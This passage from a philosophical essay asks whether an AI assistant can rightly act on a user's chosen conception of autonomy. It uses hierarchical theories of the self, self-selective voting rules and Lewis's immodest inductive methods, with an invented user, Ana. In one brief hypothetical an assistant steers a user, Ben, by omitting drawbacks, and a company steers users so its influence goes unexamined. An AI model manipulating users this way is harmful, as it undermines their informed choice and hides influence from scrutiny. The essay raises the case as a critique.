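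Anderson argues that neither group can properly account for how people claim to be autonomous, dispute one another's claims and resolve these disputes. He thinks this is because both groups treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter, when it is a normative and practical one. Ana's sister is having such a dispute with the company. She might accept the company's whole account of how Ana's attitudes are arranged and still want to know what gives the company the right to act on them.

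Another diagnosis is that hierarchical theories are incomplete. They explain what makes a desire a person's own by her endorsement of it, but they can explain what makes the endorsement hers only by a further endorsement. Some philosophers think this gap is the underlying problem, because whatever filled it would stop the regress and also distinguish harmless origins from harmful ones. Christman suggests that a further condition on identification, which must be something other than higher-order approval, might answer the regress and origin problems and Friedman's doubts about the true self. He leaves open whether anyone can find such a condition.

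Dropping the requirement of endorsement may not remove the gap. Taylor, in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, discusses theories that allow an action to be autonomous even if the person has done nothing to sanction it. These theories are meant to avoid the regress, because they require no act of sanctioning that would itself need sanctioning. But Taylor thinks they have their own incompleteness problem.

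### From desires to conceptions

The levels in a hierarchical theory correspond roughly to levels in the proposal to let users choose:

| Hierarchical theory | The proposal | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Request | "Run the finances as he wishes, and never suggest alternatives" |
| Endorsement of the desire | Conception choice | She picks the procedural conception |
| Endorsement of the endorsement | Judging conception | The standard by which the assistant accepts her pick |

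Ana ran into the regress when the assistant asked her to choose again. The authority problem appears when her choice conflicts with something else she says. Suppose Ana chose the procedural conception because she believes nobody should question a wife's decisions. She later asks the assistant what she would live on if her husband left her. This question goes against her standing order, and if higher levels outrank lower ones, her choice and the order it protects should prevail. But Ana may be like the woman who hates the dishes, in that the question is her own and the principle came from her upbringing. The origin problem also applies to her choice, which could be a product of the same upbringing or of how the assistant worded the menu.

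Choosing a conception of autonomy is only partly like endorsing a desire. An endorsement favours a particular desire, while a chosen conception is a test that the request may fail. If Ana had picked the substantive conception, she would have chosen a standard that counts against her own instruction. A judging conception also isn't an attitude of Ana's unless she picks it herself. A solution at one level may therefore not work at another. For example, Ana could be wholeheartedly committed to letting her husband handle the money without being committed to any view about what makes a choice autonomous.

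### Owning a choice and having permission to act on it

Frankfurt's regress concerns what makes a desire someone's own, which is a fact about that person and could be true even if nobody ever found out. The regress objection instead concerns what entitles an assistant to act on someone's choice, which is a question about how others may treat that person.

Christman takes a similar distinction from Thomas Hill, between autonomy as a psychological condition and autonomy as a right. In Christman's example, parents keep secretly buying things for their adolescent daughter, including her clothes and her car, and surprising her with them. They violate her right to autonomy by treating her as if she couldn't decide for herself, even though they don't prevent her from reflecting on her tastes. A defender of the menu could use this example, like the dentist example, to argue that Ana's pick binds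 because the decision is hers to make, however she reached it.

However, Christman also thinks that the right gets its meaning from the psychological condition. The right protects a person's ability to govern herself, so we need an account of that ability to know what would violate the right. On a procedural account, an assistant that questions Ana's considered instruction could be treating her like the daughter. On Benson's account, asking whether she undervalues herself might restore an ability she has lost. The assistant can't tell which of these it would be doing just from knowing that Ana has a right to autonomy.

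The origin problem remains after the change of question and becomes harder. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made an addict. He says that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, so a craving that another person caused can still be the addict's own. But even if Frankfurt is right, the person who caused the craving can't cite the addict's enthusiasm as permission to supply him. Similarly, if the assistant's wording steered Ana towards the procedural conception, the company couldn't use her choice to justify its silence about the savings, even if she now endorsed that choice completely. Copp's point still limits this argument, because if an ordinary upbringing were enough to disqualify a choice, the assistant couldn't act on anyone's choice.

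The authority problem survives in a more practical form. The assistant needs a way to choose between Ana's messages when two of them conflict, and a rule can provide one without identifying which of her attitudes is the real Ana. A bank similarly follows the latest valid instruction on an account without asking which instruction expresses the customer's deepest self. But Watson's objection still applies to the menu. Ana's pick is one more message from Ana, and it governs the others because a designer built a settings page that gives it this role. The designer's ranking therefore determines whether she gets a full answer to her late-night question.

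The regress changes more than the other two problems when applied to an assistant. In Frankfurt's theory, if every endorsement needs a further endorsement, there may be nothing that makes a desire the person's own. An assistant can always stop at a rule, as a legal system stops at its highest court. So the regress is a problem only for the claim that Ana's own choice, and not somebody else's rule, ultimately entitles the assistant to act.

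Ending Frankfurt's regress wouldn't be enough to end the assistant's. Even if some fact about Ana made an endorsement hers without a further endorsement, the assistant would have to be able to detect that fact, and a company that told it to look for the fact would be selecting a judging conception. Finding such a fact would still help, because the company could then base the standing of her pick on something about Ana herself, not only on its own rule.

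## Ways of ending the regress within the person

Ana's choice can get its authority from Ana only if something about her counts as her own without further support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy explains why such a thing is hard to find. People can govern themselves only because they can step back from their motives and judge them, but the regress would end only at an attitude that nobody can step back from.

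Even then, the attitude might not represent the person. A jingle can be stuck in someone's head without being her point of view. A company must also use the same stopping point for all its users, including those who think it is the wrong one, a problem that doesn't arise for a philosopher thinking about her own will.

### Deciding, and checking a sum

Frankfurt first said that a decisive commitment ends the regress, and Watson called this arbitrary. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) traces Frankfurt's later attempts to answer him. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt admits that his talk of commitment was obscure but denies that stopping has to be arbitrary. A man who adds up a column of figures could go on checking his sum forever, since each check might contain a mistake. But he can reasonably stop once his results agree and he has no reason to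 expect a different one. Similarly, someone deciding which desire to act on can stop when she has no remaining doubts and expects none.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) describes a similar view, in which a person's decision to accept certain values isn't arbitrary if she judges that further reflection would confirm it. That judgment gives her a reason to stop reflecting.

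Frankfurt also thinks that deciding changes a person's relation to their desires. He imagines a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on a success but notices a spiteful wish to hurt him. If the man decides in favor of the compliment, the spite may remain, but it now conflicts with the man himself rather than with another of his desires.

Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that people can't settle whether any questions remain by deciding that none do. An unresolved matter will raise questions for an observant person regardless of what anyone has decided. If Ana stops because she has run out of stamina or interest, the desire she stops at gains no authority from that. Piper is criticizing Frankfurt's early account, but she thinks his later one has the same defect. Frankfurt accepts that a person who expects no further doubts may be wrong,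 and says that this only makes her commitment risky. Piper replies that a person whose expectation leaves no room for error hasn't properly considered the risk, so her commitment is unjustified.

The comparison with arithmetic also helps Frankfurt less than it seems to. A matching second total is evidence because the man is unlikely to make the same mistake twice. But if he uses the same broken calculator each time, ten matching totals are no better than one. Likewise, each time Ana rereads the menu, she will judge it with the same low opinion of herself. Her sister distrusts that opinion, so Ana's consistent answers won't reassure her.

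A sum also has a correct total before anyone works it out, whereas Frankfurt thinks that a person's decision makes a desire her own. If he is right, there was nothing for her to discover by checking before she decided. If she did discover something, then the fact she discovered, rather than her decision, makes the desire hers.

### When nothing prompts further doubt

By 1992, in "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt had accepted that his account of decisions didn't stop the regress. He turned instead to satisfaction, a state in which the whole mind has no tendency to change its condition. A woman sitting comfortably doesn't have to decide to stay in her chair, because she has no urge to move. In the same way, someone who is wholehearted about a desire has no inclination to alter her endorsement of it. Satisfaction isn't a further attitude, so there is nothing for a higher attitude to endorse.

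Accepting one's own motives ends the regress more convincingly than a decision does, and it fits how people usually live. Frankfurt (2004) says in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* that this acceptance is "the default condition", which people rarely notice, and that they disown a motive only when something about it repels them. He imagines suddenly wanting to kill a son he loves. The desire is real, but he doesn't accept it, so the fact that a shot would kill the boy gives him no reason at all to fire.

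Acceptance in this sense doesn't require approval. Frankfurt says that people may consent to their motives gladly or "in weary resignation", and either way the motives become their own. Ana may have settled on the procedural conception because she stopped expecting anything else years ago. If resigned acceptance is enough, her choice is as much her own as anyone else's is theirs. Frankfurt could accept this, since he is asking which motives belong to a person, not which are good for her. But Ana's sister wants to know why the company is entitled to rely on that choice. Ana's lack of inner opposition might come from contentment, exhaustion, or having learned early not to object, and in all three cases it counts as acceptance under Frankfurt's definition.

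She might also lack doubts because she lacks the words for them. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends Frankfurt against critics who look for moral foundations in his work, arguing that he wanted to explain how people avoid being passive towards what they care about. But it criticises him for neglecting the role of language and interpretation in people's inner lives. Ana may have had no phrase for undervaluing herself until she read the menu, and the phrase could unsettle her a week later.

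Peeters thinks that satisfaction is too weak a condition and that it conflicts with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active. Other critics object to the ideal of inner harmony. Velleman argues that Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father, became ill because he disowned the hatred, which is close to what Frankfurt recommends to people with conflicting desires. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, while identifying with its rival doesn't. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* presents wholeheartedness as only one of two models of integrity, and one with substantial drawbacks. Elijah Millgram rejects the mainstream view that a divided agent is defective.

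A company that used satisfaction as its test would be taking a side in this dispute. Ana's choice would count as her own, but a user who remained torn between the procedural and substantive conceptions would have no choice of his own. Being torn seems reasonable, since philosophers disagree about these conceptions too.

### What Ana values

Watson tried to stop the regress without adding another level of desire. In *Free Agency* (1975), he distinguishes valuing something from wanting it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet, but neither sees anything good in what they want. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and honest with herself, define a good and defensible life. Together with her factual beliefs, they lead her to judgments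 about what to do. She is a free agent to the extent that these judgments move her to act.

A person's values make up her standpoint. She can reject some of them, but only on the basis of others she still holds. Watson argues that if she rejected them all at once, she would have no standpoint left and would no longer be an agent.

Watson doesn't count attitudes that a person merely absorbed as her values. Someone may recoil from divorce because she learned to, and even call it wicked, while seeing no justification for staying married. An assistant using his account would ask whether Ana, in a cool moment, believes that wives should defer or just feels guilty when she doesn't defer. A choice that came only from guilt wouldn't express her values, but one that came from a calm belief that deference is part of a good marriage would, even though she learned this as a girl.

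Watson's argument shows only that a person can't reject all of their values at once. Ana could still reject her belief in deference, which her pick depends on. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame report a similar objection from Velleman, that people can be alienated from their values as well as from their higher-order desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a woman who concludes that she has an overriding reason to give up her child for adoption but can't recognise herself in doing it.

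Piper thinks that Watson's word "defensible" assumes what he has to show. If a person's values end the regress because they are defensible, someone must explain what makes them defensible. Piper supposes that her favourite activity is howling at the moon and asks why this shouldn't define a good life for her. She argues that unless Watson can answer, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. Watson could reply that he was identifying a person's values, not justifying them, so howling is one of Piper's values if she sincerely judges it good. This reply is fair, but by the same test Ana's belief in deference counts as one of her values.

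It is also doubtful that people's values always represent them better than their desires do. Piper holds that whichever motive causes an action expresses the self at that moment. According to *Frankfurt II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Watson later acknowledged that people may freely do something they don't think best because it is fun or thrilling. An assistant built on Watson's original view would suit users who live by stated principles. Users who trust their affections more than their principles would think it gave their principles too much weight, as Friedman's dishwasher might.

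### Policies that hold a life together

Michael Bratman accepts Watson's objection to Frankfurt and looks for something with more authority than another desire. His article *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) begins from three features of adults: they reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies that organise their activity, and they see themselves as persisting through time. His theory combines these in the idea of a self-governing policy, a general intention about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. A man with a temper might have a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge.

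*Structures of Agency*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Bratman's essay collection of the same name, explains why the policy should represent the man's own view when the desire doesn't. On a view of identity that goes back to John Locke, psychological ties between someone's earlier and later selves make her the same person over time. Bratman thinks intentions form these ties especially well. If Ana intends on Monday to pay the gas bill on Friday, her intention refers to herself as the person who will pay it. A desire might last from Monday to Friday without referring to her later self. Since policies do so much to connect a person's earlier and later selves, Bratman concludes that she governs herself when her policies control her desires.

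This gives an answer to the authority problem as well as the regress, and it fits the menu well because choosing a conception is itself adopting a policy about weights. By picking the procedural conception, Ana decides to give weight to her considered instructions and none to signs of low self-regard. She can do this without knowing which conception is best. Bratman wants his theory to cover people like Jean-Paul Sartre's young Frenchman, who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The young man's beliefs about what is good don't determine which he should choose, but he can still adopt a policy of putting one before the other. Someone facing three disputed conceptions of autonomy is in a similar position.

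However, a new setting isn't yet a policy that has organised anyone's life. The policy that has organised Ana's life for years is probably her deference to her husband. If the assistant waits until she has lived with her choice for a while, the choice lacks authority in the meantime. If the assistant treats her choice as authoritative immediately because it fits her old policy, the assistant relies on the deference that worries her sister.

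People can also make plans without governing themselves. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues that an unwilling addict who plans may have stable intentions without being, in the relevant sense, the author of what he does. Bratman could answer that plans for getting a drug aren't policies about what should count as a reason, but then a plan's authority doesn't come from the stability of the intentions. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that people can govern themselves while defying plans they made earlier. When Ana asks late at night what she would live on if her husband left, she departs from her policy, but it would be strange to conclude from this alone that the question isn't really hers.

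The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Bratman says little in support of the Lockean view, and doubts that policies exclude as much as he thinks. Bratman holds that a policy against acting on one's desire for revenge rules out reasoning from both "I desire revenge" and "revenge is a justifying consideration". The reviewer thinks these are different considerations, so a policy about one may not cover the other. Ana's policy of giving her own wishes no weight might therefore exclude "I want some savings" but not "anyone in my position needs some savings". The assistant would have to know whether her policy excludes both before it could decide if mentioning the savings account went against it.

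In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman asks whether the norms of planning would survive a planning agent's own reflection. Perhaps they would for someone who already plans. But a user who improvises, or who thinks her past self shouldn't bind her present one, has less reason to let an assistant judge her choice of a conception of autonomy by how well it fits her plans.

### A motive that nobody can review

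According to the University of Notre Dame notes, Velleman looks for a state of mind whose influence a person could never review in practical thought. If she could review it, she might fail to identify with it. She also directs every review herself, so whatever plays her part must do the reviewing. Velleman proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. He understands reasons as considerations that make an action intelligible to the person doing it, so this is also a desire to do what makes sense to oneself. He begins *Practical Reflection* with someone looking in a mirror, who is both trying to see her face and presenting it to be seen. People similarly try both to understand their conduct and to make it understandable.

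Anyone who questions this desire relies on it. If Ana asks whether she should care about acting for reasons, she is asking for a reason. Velleman thinks she couldn't suppress the desire without also suppressing her capacity to be an agent. So the regress does seem to end here, at something we can plausibly identify with Ana herself.

But if the desire is behind everything she does, it is also present when she fails to govern herself, so it can't distinguish her autonomous actions from the others. An addict who hates his addiction, for example, can still explain why he is going to his dealer. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same objection to a similar candidate, the desire to be a self-governing agent.

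The lecture notes suggest that Velleman moves between two desires. A person can't remain an agent without the desire to act for some reason or other, but that desire doesn't help her choose between competing reasons. The desire to act for the best reasons would help her choose, but she could lose it and still act.

Ana's procedural pick makes sense to her, and so would the substantive pick she might make in the second round. If the assistant asks which makes more sense given how she sees herself, it will tend to favour whatever suits a woman who thinks her wishes hardly count. A company that only required users to have some reason for their pick would face few objections, but it would have to accept every deliberate pick.

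### A preference that includes itself

Keith Lehrer proposes a single preference that covers every level. Suppose Ana prefers the procedural conception, prefers to have that preference, and so on. She might also prefer to have this whole set of preferences, with her preference for the set included in it. She then needs no further preference to approve her preference for the set, because it already applies to itself.

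This closes the series, but it doesn't explain why the inclusive preference has authority. Carl woke up one morning wanting his love of painting to stop motivating him. He could extend this whim to include itself, and it would still be a whim. As with Graham Priest's line of objects, either everything in the set has authority or nothing does, and the fact that the preference applies to itself doesn't settle which.

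A defender could also require that the person have the other preferences in the set because she prefers to have them. This would exclude some planted preferences, but Ana would probably fail the condition, since she deferred to people long before she had any view about what to prefer. Most people would fail it for much of what they care about. Their love for their parents, for example, didn't arise from a preference to love them. A company that adopted this version would favour people who have deliberately shaped who they are.

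### How the attitude arose

Many of these theories leave the origin problem unsolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds that brainwashers could even make someone's endorsements respond well to reasons. Alfred Mele describes Ann, a dedicated philosopher, and her less driven colleague Beth. Their dean has Beth brainwashed, without her knowledge, into holding the same values as Ann. The two now have matching attitudes at every level, but Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous in her devotion to work, because the way Beth acquired her values bypassed her ability to assess and revise what she cares about.

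Christman's historical condition is roughly that a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she paid attention to that process, as long as she is minimally rational and not deceiving herself, and nothing is impairing her reflection.

Frankfurt rejects this approach. In his 2004 lectures, he disagrees with Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. He thinks their responsibility depends on how they now define and manage themselves, not on how they came to be in the situation they face. Someone who was always easily frightened, and who now decides not to let her fears guide her actions, has taken charge of herself whatever caused the fears. That seems right about her, but it is harder to believe about Beth, because the brainwashers also produced the attitudes with which she would take charge.

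Judging an attitude by its history could start its own regress, since earlier attitudes shape later ones. Christman and Mele can avoid this by asking about a person's abilities instead of requiring an earlier autonomous choice. A small child's first values aren't a problem for Mele's account, because the child hasn't yet developed powers of assessment that anyone could bypass.

Defenders of historical accounts still have to say which influences impair a person's reflection without presupposing an account of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes two attempts. One is to say that harmful influences make a person's reasoning less sensitive to the reasons there are. The other is to say that they prevent her from developing the self-respect or self-trust she needs to have her own point of view. Different substantive conceptions of autonomy already make these demands, so a designer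 who used history to judge Ana's choice would be relying on conceptions from the menu she chose from.

Suppose Ana reflects on how her mother taught her to put other people first, and doesn't mind. On Christman's condition, her deference is her own unless the same lesson impaired her ability to question it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar woman, who has learned that women should be subordinate to men and judges, on reflection, that she is leading a good life. It suggests that she lacks the capacity to reflect critically on her higher-order values. But theorists disagree about what such reflection requires. Some think she must be able to get enough distance from any value to question it. Others, like Dworkin, require procedural independence, and still others require an ability to revise her values in the light of objectively reasonable ones. Ana might do well on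 the first two accounts and badly on the third.

An assistant would have trouble applying any historical condition. It can't observe Ana's childhood, and questioning her about it before letting her use a settings page would be intrusive. If it did ask, she would describe her past through the same outlook whose origin is in doubt.

### One test for every user

Two more invented users show how far the tests diverge. Dev has thought hard about the menu and picked the substantive conception because he believes people should challenge one another, but part of him still wants to be left alone. Gita has always wanted assistants to speak up. Last week someone hypnotised her into picking the procedural conception and feeling settled about it, but left the rest of her values and policies as they were.

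| What makes a pick the user's own | Ana | Dev | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no tendency to change it | Counts | Doesn't count, because he is torn | Counts |
| It expresses her values | Counts if she sincerely believes in deference | Counts | Doesn't count |
| It fits policies that organise her life | Counts if her deference is such a policy | Counts if he has long lived by his belief | Doesn't count |
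| It makes sense to her | Counts | Counts | Counts if she can give herself a reason for it |
| She prefers her whole set of preferences, including that preference | Counts if she does | Counts only if he also prefers to be torn | Counts if the hypnotist was thorough |
| It arose in the right way | Depends on what her upbringing did to her judgment | Counts if nothing impaired his reflection | Doesn't count |

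No test is both demanding and uncontroversial. Almost nobody would object to requiring only that a choice make sense to the user, but Gita's choice may well pass that test. Frankfurt would dispute the grounds of the tests that reject her choice. His own test rejects Dev's, though many people would think Dev had chosen more carefully than anyone else.

A designer could try combining the tests. If the company accepted only picks that passed all of them, it would leave Dev, and probably many other thoughtful users, without a conception. If it accepted any pick that passed at least one, Gita's would count because she feels settled. The rule for combining the tests would be as disputable as the tests themselves.

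A lower standard fits the fact that users needn't be ideally self-governing to have their picks respected, but it may require too little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, attempts to state the minimum conditions of self-government tend to arrive at the conditions for acting at all. If so, the company would be checking only that Ana meant to press the button. Owning an attitude also differs from being autonomous. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* distinguishes desires that happen to be a person's own from those she would need to have to be autonomous. Ana's pick could be entirely hers and still not be the autonomous choice that premise 2 requires.

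One of these theories may nevertheless be correct, but a company that built it in would still be making the outsider's selection.

A person can choose to use one of these tests on herself. Bea could give up her rule that every endorsement needs another, adopt Frankfurt's test, and treat her decision about meat as settled once she has no inner conflict about it. She could also drop the test if it served her badly. But a company that applies the same test to everyone decides that Dev's pick doesn't count and Gita's does, although neither of them agreed to be judged that way. Letting them choose the test would restart the regress.

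## When a conception confirms or condemns the choice that selected it

The assistant could judge Ana's pick by the conception she has just picked, which would avoid asking her for a second choice. If the pick passes, the company can tell her sister that Ana chose the procedural conception and that, by that conception, she chose it autonomously. This is circular, but some circular support may be legitimate, as Alston argued about perception and memory. It therefore matters which picks would pass their own test, and how much the sister could learn from a pass.

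Let v(j, x) be 1 if the user's choice of conception x is autonomous under the judging conception j, and 0 otherwise. A choice of x is self-confirming if v(x, x) = 1 and self-condemning if v(x, x) = 0. A menu of three conceptions gives nine values for each user. In the tables below, the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the three values v(x, x).

### Ana, Ben and Chen

Suppose that the menu offers simple versions of the three conceptions. The procedural version asks whether the user understood the options and picked one without pressure or manipulation. The substantive version asks only whether the pick expresses self-respect, and the relational version asks only whether the user is free from domination. Ana's table then looks like this:

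| Judging conception | Ana picks procedural | Ana picks substantive | Ana picks relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Substantive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relational | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she picks the procedural conception, the three standards give the same verdicts as before, with a doubtful verdict counted as 0. The top and bottom rows are uniform because neither her understanding of the menu nor her husband's control of the money depends on what she picks. In the middle row, the substantive and relational picks pass because we assume she would make them only if she had begun to think her own interests deserved some protection. The procedural and substantive conceptions would therefore each confirm her choice of them, and the relational conception would condemn her choice of it.

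Ben has a firm sense of his own worth, and nobody has power over him. But his assistant steered him to his pick by leaving out its drawbacks, and it would have done the same for either of the others.

| Judging conception | Ben picks procedural | Ben picks substantive | Ben picks relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Substantive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relational | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For Ben, the procedural pick condemns itself and the other two confirm themselves.

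Chen respects himself, depends on nobody, and has thought about the menu without any steering. Every pick he could make confirms itself, and the other two conceptions accept it as well:

| Judging conception | Chen picks procedural | Chen picks substantive | Chen picks relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Substantive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relational | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Other versions of the conceptions would change these entries. Benson's condition concerns how Ana regards herself in general, so on his version the middle row of her table could be all zeros, and only her procedural pick would confirm itself. The middle row would also change if she picked the substantive conception out of deference to the assistant, as she did in the second round. On Westlund's relational theory, Ana might pass, because she may well be disposed to answer for her commitments when challenged. Most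 substantive theories also require a decent procedure, so they would reject Ben's picks, and a theory of domination might treat an assistant that steers its user as having power over him. With both changes, none of Ben's picks would confirm itself. Whoever writes the menu therefore affects which picks pass by choosing which version of each conception to include.

### Several winners

Two of the conceptions Ana could choose would confirm her choice of them, so the company could defend either one in the same way, even though the assistant would treat her savings differently under each.

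Voting rules can produce the same result. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, study groups that must choose a voting rule as well as an outcome, and ask whether a rule would choose itself. In one of their examples, 19 voters rank four options:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, c, b, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 5 | c, a, b, d |
| 6 | d, b, a, c |

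Plurality voting, which counts only first places, picks d. If the two leaders, c and d, go to a runoff, c wins. Option b beats each of the others head to head, so b wins under any rule that always picks such an option. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, picks a.

Now suppose the voters use each of these four rules to choose among the same four rules. They care only about results, so each voter ranks the rules in the same order as the options they lead to. The second vote then repeats the first, and each rule wins the vote held under it. The group therefore learns nothing about which rule to adopt.

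Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, applies a stricter test, in which a rule must choose itself whatever the voters' rankings are and whichever finite set of rival rules it faces. If voters are indifferent between some of the rules, the rule passes if it chooses itself under at least one way of breaking the ties. Among rules that treat all options alike and pick any option everyone ranks first, the only ones that pass when there are at least three options are dictatorships, which always pick one particular voter's favourite.

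The Borda count fails this test in an example from Koray and Slinko with three voters and five options. Two voters rank the options a, b, c, d, e, and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda count picks b, which everyone ranks second, while a dictatorship of the first voter would pick a. But two of the three voters prefer a to b, so if they use the Borda count to choose between the two rules, the dictatorship wins.

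Koray and Slinko think it is too demanding to test a rule against rivals that no society would consider, so they exclude rules that sometimes pick an option when everyone prefers another. If there are at least three voters and the rivals include a wide enough range of the remaining rules, a second type of rule also passes. This rule eliminates any option if everyone prefers some other option to it, then picks the remaining option that a particular voter likes least. So which rules pass depends partly on which rivals the society allows.

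Koray's theorem doesn't imply that a self-confirming conception of autonomy is dictatorial. A voting rule has to choose itself over its rivals, whereas a conception only has to accept the user's choice of it, and it may accept her choice of a rival too. Ana is also the only voter, so any rule that picks what everyone ranks first picks her favourite, and that "dictatorship" is what the proposal intends. The theorem would be more relevant if Ana's whole household had to vote on a conception. But the example with 19 voters still applies, because it shows that several incompatible rules can each pass their own test in the same situation.

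### How little passing shows

Some conceptions make the test very easy to pass. A conception on which every choice is autonomous would confirm its own selection by every user, including one whose husband dictated the pick, while a conception on which no choice is ever autonomous would always condemn its own selection. The difference comes from how lenient the conceptions are and gives no reason to think that the lenient one is correct. A defender of the menu might say that it doesn't matter how many picks would confirm themselves, because the test only has to check the one Ana made. But her pick could pass just because the conception she chose is lenient.

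In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, David Lewis (1971) describes the same problem in choosing an inductive method, which is a rule for how strongly to believe a hypothesis given the evidence. We want the most accurate method, but we need a method to estimate how accurate each one is. Lewis compares this to having several consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where we would have to know which one to trust before we could rely on its rankings.

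Lewis says that one method recommends a second if, by the first method's estimates, no rival is more accurate than the second. A method is "immodest" if it recommends itself. Lewis says immodesty is "too easy to come by", and borrows the example of a fortune-teller who is asked whether crystal-gazing is reliable, looks into her crystal ball, and sees the answer "Yes".

Ben's case is worse than the fortune-teller's, because a self-confirming pick can hide the influence that produced it. If the assistant steers him to the substantive conception, his pick passes that conception's own test, because the simple version on the menu ignores steering. A company that wanted its influence to go unexamined could therefore steer every self-respecting user to such a conception. Similarly, if Ana's husband wanted her pick to stand, the procedural conception would suit him, because it ignores who controls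 the money.

It might seem better if only one conception confirmed itself, since there would then be no tie to break. Lewis's main result is about a case like this. Rudolf Carnap had described a family of inductive methods that differ in a single number, λ, which measures how cautiously a method learns. Suppose that things come in k kinds, and that a sample of s things contains n of a certain kind. The method with number λ then gives the next thing the following probability of being of that kind:

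(n + λ/k) / (s + λ)

This is the share that kind would have if λ imaginary things, spread evenly over the k kinds, were added to the sample. If balls are either red or white and the only one seen so far is red, the method with λ = 2 gives the next ball a 2/3 chance of being red, while the method with λ = 0 makes red certain.

Lewis measures accuracy as Carnap did, by the average squared error in estimating how common each kind is. He proves that, if the evidence is a complete description of a sample, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest. But if the sample is empty or everything in it is of the same kind, the immodest method is λ = 0. After one red ball, the only method that recommends itself is the one that gives probability 1 to the next ball being red. Lewis thinks adopting that method would plainly be unreasonable. He still requires immodesty, but suggests changing the measure of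 accuracy or considering methods outside Carnap's family.

The result also depends heavily on how accuracy is estimated. If the estimate omits circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out, every one of Carnap's methods recommends itself, so the test excludes none of them.

Lewis proved that there is always exactly one winner, but that does not hold in the tables. Ana has two self-confirming picks, Chen has three, and a stricter menu could leave Ben with none. The unwelcome part of Lewis's result does have a counterpart, however. On Benson's version of the substantive conception, Ana's only self-confirming pick may be the procedural one, which would require the assistant to say nothing about her savings. Learning that no other pick passed its own test would do little to reassure her sister.

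### A pick that condemns itself

Lewis argues that failing the test is more informative than passing it. If people use a method they trust to estimate accuracy and find that a rival is more accurate, they should trust the rival instead. They may have to switch several times before they reach a method they can go on trusting. Immodesty is therefore necessary for a good method, but not sufficient.

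In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, Adam Elga (2010) defends a similar requirement. He imagines a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* always rates itself the best consumer magazine, and asks the editors to be as rigorous about magazines as they are about toasters. Elga thinks the editors have a good answer and aren't making an arbitrary exception for themselves. By recommending certain toasters, they present their recommendations as good ones, and they can't consistently do that while saying that a magazine with contrary recommendations is better.

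Elga applies this to disagreement. On a conciliatory view, people should become less confident of a claim when an adviser they trust, with the same evidence, disagrees with them. But advisers also disagree about whether conciliatory views are correct, and when that happens, people who hold such a view should, by its own standard, become less confident of it. Elga concludes that conciliatory views can lead to incoherent advice, and that people should yield to advisers on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement.

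Ana's choice of the relational conception seems to cause a similar conflict. Under the proposal, the assistant applies whichever conception she autonomously chose. If she chooses the relational one, the assistant has to apply it, but by that conception she didn't choose it autonomously. A designer could copy Elga's solution by using the chosen conception to judge all of Ana's later instructions but not the choice itself.

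However, Elga's justification for the exception doesn't carry over to conceptions of autonomy. The editors would contradict themselves if they preferred a magazine whose advice conflicted with theirs. Someone who holds the relational conception can say without contradiction that it is correct and that Ana, who has no power at home, didn't autonomously choose it. Unlike Lewis's methods, the relational conception also gives Ana no reason to switch to a rival, because it rejects all three of the picks in her table. But the company can't claim that it may apply the conception because she chose it. The company could still apply the conception because it thinks it is correct, but then it would be selecting the conception as an outsider.

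If the company insists on relying on Ana's choice, the assistant may go back and forth. It adopts the relational conception because she picked it, finds that her pick doesn't count under that conception, and drops it. If it then falls back on the procedural conception, under which her pick does count, it has to adopt the relational one again.

Christensen (2013) discusses a similar back-and-forth in *Epistemic Modesty Defended* before defending conciliatory views against Elga's argument. Connie is 99% confident that people should give ground to those who disagree with them. Steadman, whose judgment she respects as much as her own, is equally confident that they should hold firm. Connie gives ground and lowers her confidence to about 50%. But she now thinks there is an even chance that she should have held firm and stayed at 99%. If she averages the two recommendations, her confidence rises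 to about 75%. That gives her more reason to give ground again, which lowers it to about 62%, and so on.

Christensen reports a solution from Matt Weiner, who starts with someone completely confident of the conciliatory view. Let c be her confidence in it after the disagreement. The conciliatory view recommends 1/2 and its rival recommends 1, and she weights each recommendation by how likely she thinks that view is to be right:

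c = c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × 1

This balances at c = 2/3, so she has somewhere to stop.

The same method gives the assistant a stopping point. Let w be the weight the assistant gives to Ana's pick of the relational conception. Her pick would have a weight of 0 under that conception and 1 under the procedural fallback, so w = w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1, which gives w = 1/2. But a weight of 1/2 doesn't settle whether the assistant should mention the savings account. The designer would also have had to choose the fallback and the averaging rule.

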